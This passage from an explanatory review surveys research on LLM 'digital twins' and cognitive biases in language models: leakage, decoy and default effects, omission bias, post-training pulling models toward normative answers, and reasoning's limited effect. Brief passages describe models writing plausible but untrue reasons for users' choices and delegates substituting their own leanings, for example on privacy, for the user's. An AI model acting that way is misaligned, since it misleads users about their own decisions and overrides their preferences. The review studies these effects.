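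| Avoid unwanted content strategically on Netflix | 31.1% | 93.9% |

The differences are large, but they don't all measure rationality. The designers of the quantitative intuition test decided that estimating was the right response, but someone who declines to guess from partial information may just be careful. For the company question, a language model (GPT-4o mini) classified each answer as a summary or an explanation. A research assistant checked 20 of these classifications and agreed with all of them, but the model might still be biased toward fluent answers written by another model.

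In the same study, personal data helped the twins describe themselves as their humans did, but not solve problems as they did. On a questionnaire about how analytical and how intuitive people consider themselves, the twins' scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the people's, and the average analytical scores were almost identical. But when the twins had an actual problem to solve, nearly all of them solved it in the same way.

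The questions about apps have a different weakness, because respondents had to tick every answer that applied. A twin that ticks more boxes than a person will look better informed and more strategic, whatever it is imitating. The twins also wanted about five kinds of control over recommendations, compared with about two for people. And they were more likely than people to say they watched or liked things just to be polite (25% compared with 11% on TikTok), which hardly suggests that they were more calculating.

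Some twins gave inconsistent answers. In the TikTok group, 51.3% of the twins answered that they never use TikTok, but 95.7% described a strategy for dealing with unwanted content on it, so at least 47% did both. These twins gave the sophisticated answer to each question separately, without staying consistent with the person they were simulating.

### Decoys and compromises

Peng and colleagues also cite two effects from consumer research that the twins failed to show. Suppose a shop sells two printers, and adds one of two others:

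| | Price | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Printer A | $100 | 60 |
| Printer B | $150 | 80 |
| Decoy | $170 | 75 |
| Premium printer | $230 | 95 |

The decoy is worse than B on both price and quality, so nobody should buy it, but its quality is higher than A's. Adding it tends to make B more popular, which marketing researchers call the attraction effect. Adding the premium printer instead makes B the middle option, which can also make it more popular. This is the compromise effect. Both effects look irrational because people learn nothing new about whether B is worth $50 more than A from seeing a third printer they don't want.

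In the experiment, 501 people and their twins chose between newly invented printers, televisions and phone plans. The people showed the attraction effect, but the twins didn't. Neither group showed the compromise effect, so its absence in the twins doesn't distinguish them from the people, although the paper's main text lists it as evidence of hyper-rationality. Adding an extreme option made the twins less likely to choose the middle one. That can be rational, since a new product may win customers from an old one.

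The attraction result is also hard to interpret. Even without a decoy, the twins far more often chose the option the decoy was supposed to help than people did. That left less room for a decoy to make that option more popular.

In a later analysis of response times, people who took longer over their choices showed the compromise effect, which complicates the idea that these effects come from carelessness. They may have chosen the middle option for a reason, such as not knowing how much quality they needed, rather than by mistake.

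### Why a famous experiment is a poor test

The electricity and organ donation questions both test the default effect. The published coefficients imply how much each default multiplied the odds of ending up with the green plan or as a donor. A multiplier of 1 would mean no effect.

| Default | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Green electricity plan | 2.7 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Registered as a donor | 1.2 (not significant) |  6.3 |

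The organ donation default swayed the twins, so they aren't simply too rational to be swayed by defaults. When the default was to be a donor, 88% of the twins remained donors, compared with 61% of the people. Peng and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which happens when a model's training data contains information about the test. The organ donation question comes word for word from a famous 2003 article by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. A model trained on text about the article can reproduce the published result without predicting what a particular person would do.

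So leakage can make a twin look human even when it isn't imitating anyone in particular. Leakage may partly explain why the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced eight biases, since those biases also came from published experiments. A twin might show a bias because the bias is well known, whether or not the person has it.

However, the electricity question is an imperfect comparison. The main text describes it as a new design, but according to the supplement, it is a published experiment from 2008 with the company names changed. If leakage explains the difference between the two results, either changing the names was enough to keep the model from matching the question to the published experiment, or the 2008 study was too obscure for the model to have learned its result. Both are plausible, but nobody has tested either. The twins' 1.3 is also in the same direction as the human effect, so they may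 have a weak default effect rather than none.

Leakage can also make twins look better than people. Earlier research had found that people share headlines more carefully after being asked to judge a headline's accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated this with 1,003 people and entertaining stories, such as a true one about the theft of a solid gold toilet. Judging accuracy first had no detectable effect on the people, but among their twins it widened the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.61 points on a six-point scale. The twins may have behaved better than the people because they were following the published finding, or because funny stories don't tempt them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

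### How strong is the evidence?

The case for hyper-rational twins rests on the 10 outcomes, out of 164, that Peng and colleagues classify as tests of rational decision-making. They registered the individual comparisons in advance, but the claim that twins are hyper-rational is exploratory because they drew it from the results afterwards. The claim combines knowing what a resort fee is, steering a Netflix feed and ignoring a decoy, and a twin could easily do one of these without the others.

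All of this evidence also comes from survey answers about hypothetical choices, such as choosing an electricity supplier or buying a printer. People may stick with defaults more often in real life because switching takes effort, or less often because their own money is at stake. The experiments show that twins answer surveys differently from people, which is enough to concern market researchers, but they don't directly show how a twin would manage someone's bank account.

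Defaults on an electricity plan may influence a twin less than a person, but a short writing exercise can influence it more. In one study, people wrote for two minutes about either a time when they felt grateful or their morning routine, and then rated how grateful they felt. Writing about gratitude raised the people's ratings by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale and the twins' by 1.33. Writing about losing control also affected the twins' feelings of control about three times as much as the people's.

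### Pulled towards the underlying model

Most of these results fit a simpler description, that twins resemble the model they run on more than the person they represent. The answers of twins with full records differed by an average of 0.175 of the scale from those of the same model without personal data, and by 0.252 from those of their own humans.

This comparison is a little unfair to the twins because people don't always answer the same question the same way. In Twin-2K-500, people's repeated answers differed from their original ones by about 0.18 of the scale, so even a perfect twin would probably be about that far from its human. But people's answers were about 0.27 away from those of the model without personal data, so a perfect twin's answers would be too. The real twins are instead closer to that model than to their humans.

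The twins were also too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than people's answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. For example, when asked about their father's education, almost all of them said he had finished high school and gone no further. That may be the best single guess when a person's record has no relevant information, but it misses the variation among more than a thousand families.

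Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on Twin-2K-500. None was significantly better than ordinary GPT-4.1, and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, was worse. Setting GPT-4.1's randomness to zero raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.23. These comparisons combine all the outcomes, so they don't show whether the newer models were more or less rational than GPT-4.1 on the few outcomes that test rationality.

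Twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues think the training data probably represents some groups better than others. Excess knowledge could add to the gap. If every twin knows what a concession recovery fee is, the twins of people who don't know are inaccurate. A delegate built this way would tend to make its largest unrequested corrections for the people least like the model.

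### Advisers instead of copies

People are not good at predicting how twins will differ from the people they simulate. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, students and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments, including the one on electricity. The actual effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the average prediction in all five experiments for human participants, but in only two for twins. Someone who lets a twin decide for them may therefore have a reasonable idea of what they would have done themselves, but a poor idea of what the twin will do.

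Peng and colleagues suggest that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies, which fits the evidence on knowledge. A twin that can explain hotel fees is a bad model of a customer who doesn't understand them, but it could be very helpful to that customer before they book.

The suggestion is less convincing where advice depends on what the person cares about. Any good assistant can explain a resort fee, so a twin's advantage would have to be that it reflects its user's values. But the twins rated targeted advertising as less intrusive on privacy than the people did, and a person's ratings of such intrusions barely correlated with their twin's. The twins also expressed more comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants. A user who asked such a twin whether to allow tracking might get an accurate explanation of tracking but a recommendation that reflects the model's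 leanings on privacy instead of the user's.

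## Which human biases do language models keep or exaggerate?

When a digital twin falls back on its underlying language model, it inherits the model's errors as well as its knowledge. Language models still make many of the mistakes that psychologists have documented in people, some of them more often than people do.

The mistakes language models make have changed over time. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave people and ten OpenAI models newly written puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days, when was the cave half full? The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59.

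| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The earliest models mostly gave confused answers because they didn't follow the puzzles well enough to fall for the traps in them. GPT-3 followed the puzzles but fell for the traps more often than people did. ChatGPT-4 hardly ever fell for them, and it still solved 88% of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. This improvement may not extend to all human biases, because the puzzles all have a right answer and many choices don't.

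### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 a set of 16 questions from classic experiments, 100 times each. Ten were about beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample. The other six were about preferences, and one of these consists of two choices:

- You have been given $1,000. Take another $500 for sure, or toss a coin for another $1,000.
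- You have been given $2,000. Lose $500 for sure, or toss a coin and lose either $1,000 or nothing.

Most people who are given $1,000 would rather gain another $500 for sure than take an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. But if they are given $2,000, most would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing than lose $500 for sure. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so anyone who cares only about the final amount should choose the same way both times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched as people do in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never did.

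| | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (out of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer models were more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. Among the older models, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Across the four companies, the newer model was 27 percentage points more likely than the older one to give a human-like answer about preferences and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Large models differed from small ones in a similar way, although the OpenAI comparison treats GPT-4o, a later model, as the small version of GPT-4.

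Both halves of this pattern could be explained by the models having seen the famous papers behind these questions, or articles about them, in training. Articles about a belief question usually explain the right answer, while articles about a preference question usually report what most people chose. A model that remembered more of these articles would give more correct answers to belief questions and more human answers to preference questions. Bini and colleagues got a result that fits this explanation when they tried to reduce the biases by telling the models to answer three of the preference questions as rational investors. When they added a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers became 29 points less common.

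They also used tasks that the models are unlikely to have memorised. In one, the models saw a chart of a fluctuating number and forecast its next values. If the number averages 0 and 40% of any deviation carries over to the next period, the best forecast after a value of 50 is 20. People tend to forecast too high, and so did the smaller models, but the larger ones were nearly right. This supports the finding on beliefs, although the larger models also forecast too high when they predicted five periods ahead.

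The new evidence on preferences is weaker. People invest more in a stock when its price chart draws attention to good days, and the larger models matched this behavior more closely than the smaller ones. But the published coefficients imply that this emphasis still had little effect on how much GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested.

### More reasoning, same bias

Reasoning at length may not reduce a language model's biases, even though psychologists often blame biases on hasty thinking. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven recent models 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number. On average, changing that detail moved the models' answers by a quarter of the scale or a little more. Models that reasoned were no less affected than comparable models that didn't, and longer reasoning did not reliably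 reduce the effect.

Of the six biases in this test, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people. Describing a choice as a gain or a loss shifted the answers in the opposite direction from people's, and three other biases also appeared reversed, though less certainly. A reversed bias is still a bias, because the answer depends on something that shouldn't matter. The test used only five scenarios per bias, so the details may not be reliable.

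These results seem to conflict with those of Bini and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted anchoring in every run, but the questions were different. Bini and colleagues asked about African countries in the United Nations, a question on which the twins didn't show anchoring either. A model might already know that answer, while the management scenarios have no answer to know. The scenarios are also less famous than the coin-toss question, so the models may be like the twins that showed a default effect only in its classic form.

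### A treat or a routine purchase

People spend more freely on a treat than on a routine purchase. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether 12 models do the same, using about 140,000 choices between standard and premium versions of household products. A sentence before the choice presented it either as a pleasure (for example, the buyer had just earned a small reward) or as a practical matter (for example, the buyer was making an ordinary purchase).

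Every model chose the premium version of a product more often for a treat than for a routine purchase, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Mentioning a reward raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised them by 36%. When the prompt said only that the buyer needed the product, the models chose much more as they did for a treat than as they did for a routine purchase. A model buying for someone with no other instructions would therefore lean towards the expensive version.

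The theory behind the experiment explains the effect in people as a shift of attention. When jam is a treat, quality counts for more and price for less:

value = a × quality − b × price

Suppose a premium jar of jam costs $4 more than the standard one and its quality is rated 30 points higher. If a shopper values each point at $0.10, the extra quality is worth $3, so the shopper buys the standard jar. If thinking of the jam as a treat raises the value of a point to $0.15, the extra quality is worth $4.50, so the shopper buys the premium jar.

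A shopper who added a flat $1.50 to the value of any premium product would make the same choice. But if the premium jar were 60 points better, this shopper would pay at most $7.50 extra for it, while the shopper who cares more about quality would pay up to $9. So a model that matches people's choices in one shop may not match them when the products change.

Sun and colleagues varied prices and quality descriptions to see how the models weighed them. They could do this for ten models and five kinds of sentence, or 50 combinations. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as people do, in only 13 combinations (26%). If each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random, about 25% would have matched people on both. The model changed in the human direction on just one of the two in 31 combinations, and on neither in six.

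Chain of thought did not reduce the effect of context on choices in the four Qwen 3 models that ran with and without it, and it increased the effect in two. It did make all four weigh price and quality as people do, but only when the context sentence practically told them which to focus on. The experiment had no human participants, so we can't tell whether the same sentences would affect people more or less than they affected the models.

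### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer doing nothing, even when acting would lead to a better result. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. So a dislike of breaking rules can't fully explain their bias.

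Most of the models also tended to answer "no", but people did not. 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

Researchers can separate the two biases by asking both questions. Suppose a model favours helping 10% of the time when asked about leaving the call and 60% when asked about staying. Its average support for helping is 35%, which researchers can compare with people's. The 50-point gap between the two rates comes from the wording.

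The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. A model with these tendencies, acting on a user's behalf, might leave a bad arrangement in place because changing it requires action, and might give away more of the user's money than the user would.

Not all newer models share the preference for "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas and scored their biases on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without reasoning, leaned towards "no" by 0.91. Nearly all of this bias came from the word "no" itself and its position after "yes" in the list of answers. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias on this test, but when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a bias of 0.42.

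Much of this depends on the format of the answer. When Huang let the models state their decisions in ordinary sentences, the decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of how acceptable each option was. A model that approves or rejects payments for someone may therefore be less reliable if it has to answer in one word than if it writes out its decision.

### Learning from the last result

All of these experiments describe the options in advance, but people often have to learn what an option is like by trying it. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose 100 times between two options with unknown payoffs. After each choice they saw what both options had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid nothing, while the gamble paid 1 point 90%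 of the time and lost 10 points otherwise:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

People took this losing gamble 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. The models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received its past results. In a second task, the gamble usually lost a point but occasionally gained 10, which made it worth taking. People took it 28% of the time, the Gemini agents about 15%, and the GPT agents 33% to 49%. The models therefore neglected rare events more than people did, except for the GPT agents in the second task.

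They also did so for a different reason. Across four tasks, picking whichever option had just given the better result matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. In the first task, the gamble beats the safe option nine times out of ten, so following this rule means choosing the gamble that often. After a 10-point loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. People were most willing to gamble about three rounds after a loss, then gradually became more wary again, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern.

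A simulation can therefore get the overall rate of gambling about right but wrongly predict what a person will do after a loss. When every prompt included the full history, the models could have worked out which option paid more on average, but they relied only slightly less on the latest result.

### A model's own biases and its picture of the user's

The models in the learning tasks were playing as themselves rather than simulating people, so the errors were their own. A model acting as a user's delegate can also err by assuming the user has a bias they don't have, or by overlooking a real one.

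A model's leanings matter most when its instructions leave a choice open. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks, without telling them how much risk to accept. All 12 were averse to risk, but some companies' models were more averse than others, so two customers with the same wishes could end up with different portfolios because they use different assistants. Moving an option in the list, or adding a clearly worse one, could also change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The models gave one-word answers, which may be why they were more cautious than GPT-4o was when it reasoned about choices between gambles.

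Researchers can tell the two kinds of error apart by asking a model both what it would choose and what a particular person would choose. When they have done something like this, as with GPT-4o and the gambles, the two answers have been similar. When Bini and colleagues told their models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, rational answers about preferences became only 3.9 points less common, and answers about beliefs didn't detectably change. These models seem to predict other people largely by giving their own answers.

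Some results could be either kind of error, or no error at all. If a buyer mentions having earned a reward, a model that picks the premium jam may be responding to an irrelevant detail or correctly inferring that the buyer wants a treat. Sun and colleagues suggest that such inferences might explain their results, but they did not test this.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Suppose a woman would pay up to $20 a month for phone insurance that pays out an average of $10 a month. The model acting for her wrongly assumes that she cares only about the average payout, which would make the insurance worth $10 to her. But the model's own risk aversion adds another $10 to what it will pay, so it buys the insurance whenever she would. If its developer then corrects the assumption about her but not the model's risk aversion, the model will pay up to $30. It will match her choices less often,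 because it will buy insurance at prices between $20 and $30, which she would refuse.

### Different errors

Someone who lets a language model choose for them exchanges their own pattern of errors for the model's. The table compares models' errors with people's, using earlier findings about people where a study had no human participants.

| Effect | Compared with people | Source | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|
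| Tempting answers to puzzles | Stronger in GPT-3, nearly absent in ChatGPT-4 | Hagendorff and colleagues | 2020–23 |
| Errors about probability and evidence | Weaker in most large models | Bini and colleagues | 2023–24 |
| Different choices for equivalent gains and losses | Similar in three of four large models | Bini and colleagues | 2023–24 |
| Anchoring in management decisions | Same direction, size not compared | Kraishan | 2024–25 |
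| Paying more for a treat | Same direction, size not compared | Sun and colleagues | 2025–26 |
| Neglect of rare events | Stronger in most cases | Horowitz and Plonsky | 2024 |
| Preference for inaction | Stronger | Cheung and colleagues | 2023–24 |
| Preference for answering "no" | Stronger (people did not show it) | Cheung and colleagues | 2023–24 |

A delegate's habits may also change faster than a person's, because a developer can replace the model behind it at any time. A user who has learned that a delegate is too quick to refuse might find that it is too quick to agree after an update.

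## Why do simulations drift towards the rational answer, and can that be changed?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, and the second explains some of the excess rationality in its simulations of people. They first train a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and ratings from people or other models. The base model learns from text in which people bluff, hold grudges and change their minds, but raters reward good answers, which may not describe what anyone would have done. The model's written reasoning, knowledge it can't set aside and the way developers score simulations may also contribute.

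### Ratings and the approved answer

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, to measure how post-training affects predictions of people's decisions. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. In one game, players took turns proposing how to split money that lost value every round. The researchers gave each model the history of the game, read off the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject", and calculated how well these correlated with the players' decisions. They also compared the models on single-round games and choices between lotteries.

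| What the models predicted | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The totals differ partly because the researchers left out comparisons in which neither model predicted well or one of them rarely gave a usable answer.

Base models kept their advantage in the longer games when both models got the same plain text, winning five comparisons to one, so the prompt format doesn't explain it. The history of the game seems to matter more. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. By then a player may be punishing an insulting offer or returning a favour, and Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models worse at predicting such reactions.

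Tuning can improve some predictions even if it pushes them towards the rational answer, because a model can predict badly by getting the problem wrong as well as by overestimating how rational people are. Suppose the textbook solution to a simple game is to choose A, and 80% of people do. A base model that only partly works out the solution might predict 55%, while a tuned model predicts 95%. The tuned model is closer, although it overestimates how many people choose the rational answer. Now suppose the players have quarrelled for five rounds and only 30% still choose A. If the base model predicts 45% and the tuned model 85%, the base model is much closer.

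The one-round games in the study were like the simple game in this example. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, so a model whose predictions moved towards the equilibrium generally moved towards people's choices too. The tuned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

The lottery result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4o, when it reasons, predicts that people will maximise expected value. Shapira and colleagues tested the models without reasoning and compared them only with each other. Correlations also don't penalise overconfidence, so a tuned model can score higher than its base model and still predict too much rationality.

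### Why a persona doesn't undo it

Telling tuned models to behave like people did not close the gap with base models in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining and negotiation tests. The prompts asked the models to predict what a human would do, or to play someone naive, emotional or selfish. Across ten wordings, base models still outperformed tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

Describing a particular person in the prompt doesn't help much either. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They found that adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers hardly changed how well models predicted that participant's responses.

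Base models again predicted people better than tuned ones in nearly every comparison. The average difference was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of tuning, but it has been growing. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models also kept improving, so newer models apparently contain more information about how people behave, but post-training hides more of it.

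A piece of theory shows how this could happen. A common form of post-training rewards highly rated answers but penalises the model for moving far from the base model. If it works perfectly, then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model correctly gives a 70% chance that a player will retaliate after a bad offer and a 30% chance that they will let it go. Raters score letting it go one point higher, and β is 0.5. The weight on letting it go becomes 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22, while the weight on retaliation stays at 0.7. The new probability of letting it go is therefore 2.22 ÷ 2.92, or about 76%. The model now predicts the opposite of what most people do.

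This fits another result from Binz and colleagues, who found that models gave the most likely response less often after tuning. Excess certainty isn't the whole explanation, because models that only became more certain of that response would still give it as often as before. But nobody has shown that ratings of a chatbot's answers affect its predictions about players in this way.

The answers raters approve of also aren't necessarily the rational ones. Raters probably like cooperative and fair answers, which could explain why GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma. Ratings are a less natural explanation for why some models maximise expected value.

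Training in mathematics is a better candidate explanation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave lotteries to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open model, the one trained for mathematical reasoning was closer to the maximiser. The experiment used only three basic pairs of lotteries, probably ones that bring out people's departures from expected value, and the models made their own choices rather than simulating people's. Still, it suggests that training a model in mathematics may also train it to treat choices as calculations.

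### When tuning helps

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It tested 45 models on 20 sets of surveys and experiments, and among large models the tuned versions predicted people's answers better than the base versions. On a scale where 0 is no better than spreading the prediction evenly over the options and 100 is a perfect prediction, tuning added up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions tuning made predictions worse.

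Part of the difference comes from how the researchers got answers from the models. They read off the base models' probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because tuned models did much better that way. So a developer can recover some of the missing variety by asking a tuned model for percentages. But this doesn't remove the lean towards rationality, which was still present in GPT-4o's percentages for the gambles.

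A base model would be harder to use as a delegate. The base models in the game study needed a rigid answer format. With looser prompts, the probability they put on usable answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. A delegate also has to follow instructions, use tools and stop when told to, which models learn in post-training. A developer could have a base model predict the user's choice and a tuned model carry it out, but companies often don't release the base versions of their best models.

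### More reasoning, little more realism

Chain of thought made predictions about gambles much more rational, but it has made little difference in most other simulations. Hu and colleagues compared four models with and without extra reasoning.

| Score out of 100 | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
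| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model deliberate where people would follow a hunch, but their data don't test this.

Simulations of people using apps and websites show much the same thing. In *OmniSimulator* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3 models use months of users' activity on a short-video platform to predict what those users would do next. Turning on the models' thinking mode made almost no difference and sometimes made predictions worse. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), reasoning didn't significantly improve GPT-5.2's simulation of where users click first. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), reasoning mostly left the models as unlike people as before, but raised their learning scores above human levels.

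Models may give the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning mostly consisted of generic justifications and shallow guesses. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compared the reasons people gave for their reactions to product ideas with reasons models wrote for them. The people's reasons predicted their reactions best, and the models' reasons often made predictions worse. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect them well enough, whereas a model might count "natural" in the product's favour because the description presents it as a benefit.

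Reasoning sometimes makes models behave more like people. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players try the buttons for a few rounds and then say which one is different. Extended reasoning made the models draw conclusions from the evidence more like people do. But people were already close to the best possible score in this game. They found the right button about 61% of the time, and the best possible strategy finds it 68% of the time. In such cases, a model that reasons better will usually look more like people too.

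### Solvers and samplers

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes between using a model as a solver, which finds the best move, and as a sampler, which produces the range of moves that real people would make. In the paper's simulations, five agents negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns, and then an authority decided any issues they had left open. The paper tested four families of models, three of them both with and without their reasoning modes.

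The agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 negotiations, including all 135 with reasoning switched on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-offer on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 looked much more human. In a scenario about electricity shortages, its agents softened their positions in 93% of negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same path. But the agents never reached an agreement, which a researcher who checked only for varied conversations would have missed.

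Agreement was possible, since simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached settled 14 of 15 negotiations. The language-model agents settled 141 of 180 when they kept short notes on who had conceded what. Making the models' word choices more random had no effect.

The study has no human players, so we don't know how often people would have agreed under these rules. According to research Andric cites, real American negotiations over regulations reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases, so zero looks far too low. By the same standard, the agents with notes agreed too often. It's also unclear whether refusing to settle was rational, because the scenarios assign no payoffs to the outcomes. The experiment shows that a model that is better at solving problems isn't automatically better at simulating people, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes simulated people too rational.

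As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose training models on a different kind of reasoning. They had a larger model explain users' behaviour in five fixed steps, one of which was to judge whether the decision was deliberate or random. They kept only the explanations that led to what the user actually did, and trained a small model on 9,881 of them. The small model's average score rose by 34%, roughly to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

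Reinforcement learning can do something similar for gambles. The model in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) was rewarded for predicting people's choices. Its reasoning still included expected values, but also covered how people feel about risk. The model predicted choices about as well as models trained on the same kind of choices without reasoning. So reasoning doesn't have to lead to the textbook answer, but it hasn't improved predictions.

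Such reasons may be untrue, which is a danger when the model acts as a user's delegate. When Chen and colleagues trained their model to predict what a user would write next, the larger model saw the real message first and then wrote reasons for it. A user who reads a delegate's explanation could easily mistake a plausible story about themselves for the real reason for the choice.

### What a model can't un-know

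Simulated people also know too much, as the twins did about hotel fees. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to answer reading exercises as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that such a pupil may not always answer correctly. The 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren who had done the exercises got 69% of the questions right, while the models got between 96% and 98.5%. Google's more capable Gemini 3.7 Flash was less realistic than the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Even random guessing, which gets 38% right, produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than the models did.

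The instruction to make a child's mistakes is hard to follow, because the model has to find the right answer, work out whether a child would miss it, and then choose the wrong answer that a child would give. Balog and Bakken instead had the model note down a limited number of facts from the text and then answer from those notes alone. This brought its scores considerably closer to the children's.

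A memory limit could make a simulated customer more realistic, but it would make an assistant acting on a user's behalf less useful, since the assistant might forget details such as the cancellation fee in a rental contract. A better design might use a model with the memory limit to predict what the user would have missed, and a model without it to tell the user about those details.

A related explanation is that written text makes people look more rational than they are. People edit what they write, and they often give tidy reasons for choices they made on impulse. They may also be more likely to post about switching electricity supplier than about forgetting to switch. This explanation is plausible but conjectural. The nearest thing to evidence is a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that models do well on one-round games partly because the training data contains many textbook treatments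 of them.

Some evidence also suggests that edited text is not the main cause. Base models and tuned models learn from largely the same text, yet base models predict people's grudges and favours far better, so the text must contain a good deal of ordinary human behaviour. Editing might still explain the cases where base models are too rational. Researchers could test this by training one model on polished writing and another on transcripts of unprepared speech, then comparing their predictions.

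### How counting matches removes a bias

Even a perfect model of a person can produce an overly rational twin if its developer scores it by its match rate. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p, and the twin independently picks A with probability q. They match when both pick A or both pick B, so

match rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If p is more than one half, the match rate rises steadily with q, so the twin with the highest match rate always picks A. For the woman who repeatedly faced the same gambles, p = 0.7 and the match rate is 0.3 + 0.4q. A twin that always picks A would match her choices 70% of the time, while one that varies as she does would match them 58% of the time.

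Suppose a man compares prices before renewing his car insurance in seven years out of ten, and otherwise lets the old policy renew. The twin with the best match rate compares prices every year, even if its developer knows exactly how often the man forgets. A company that simulated a hundred customers like him this way would predict that none lets the policy renew, when about 30 do in a typical year.

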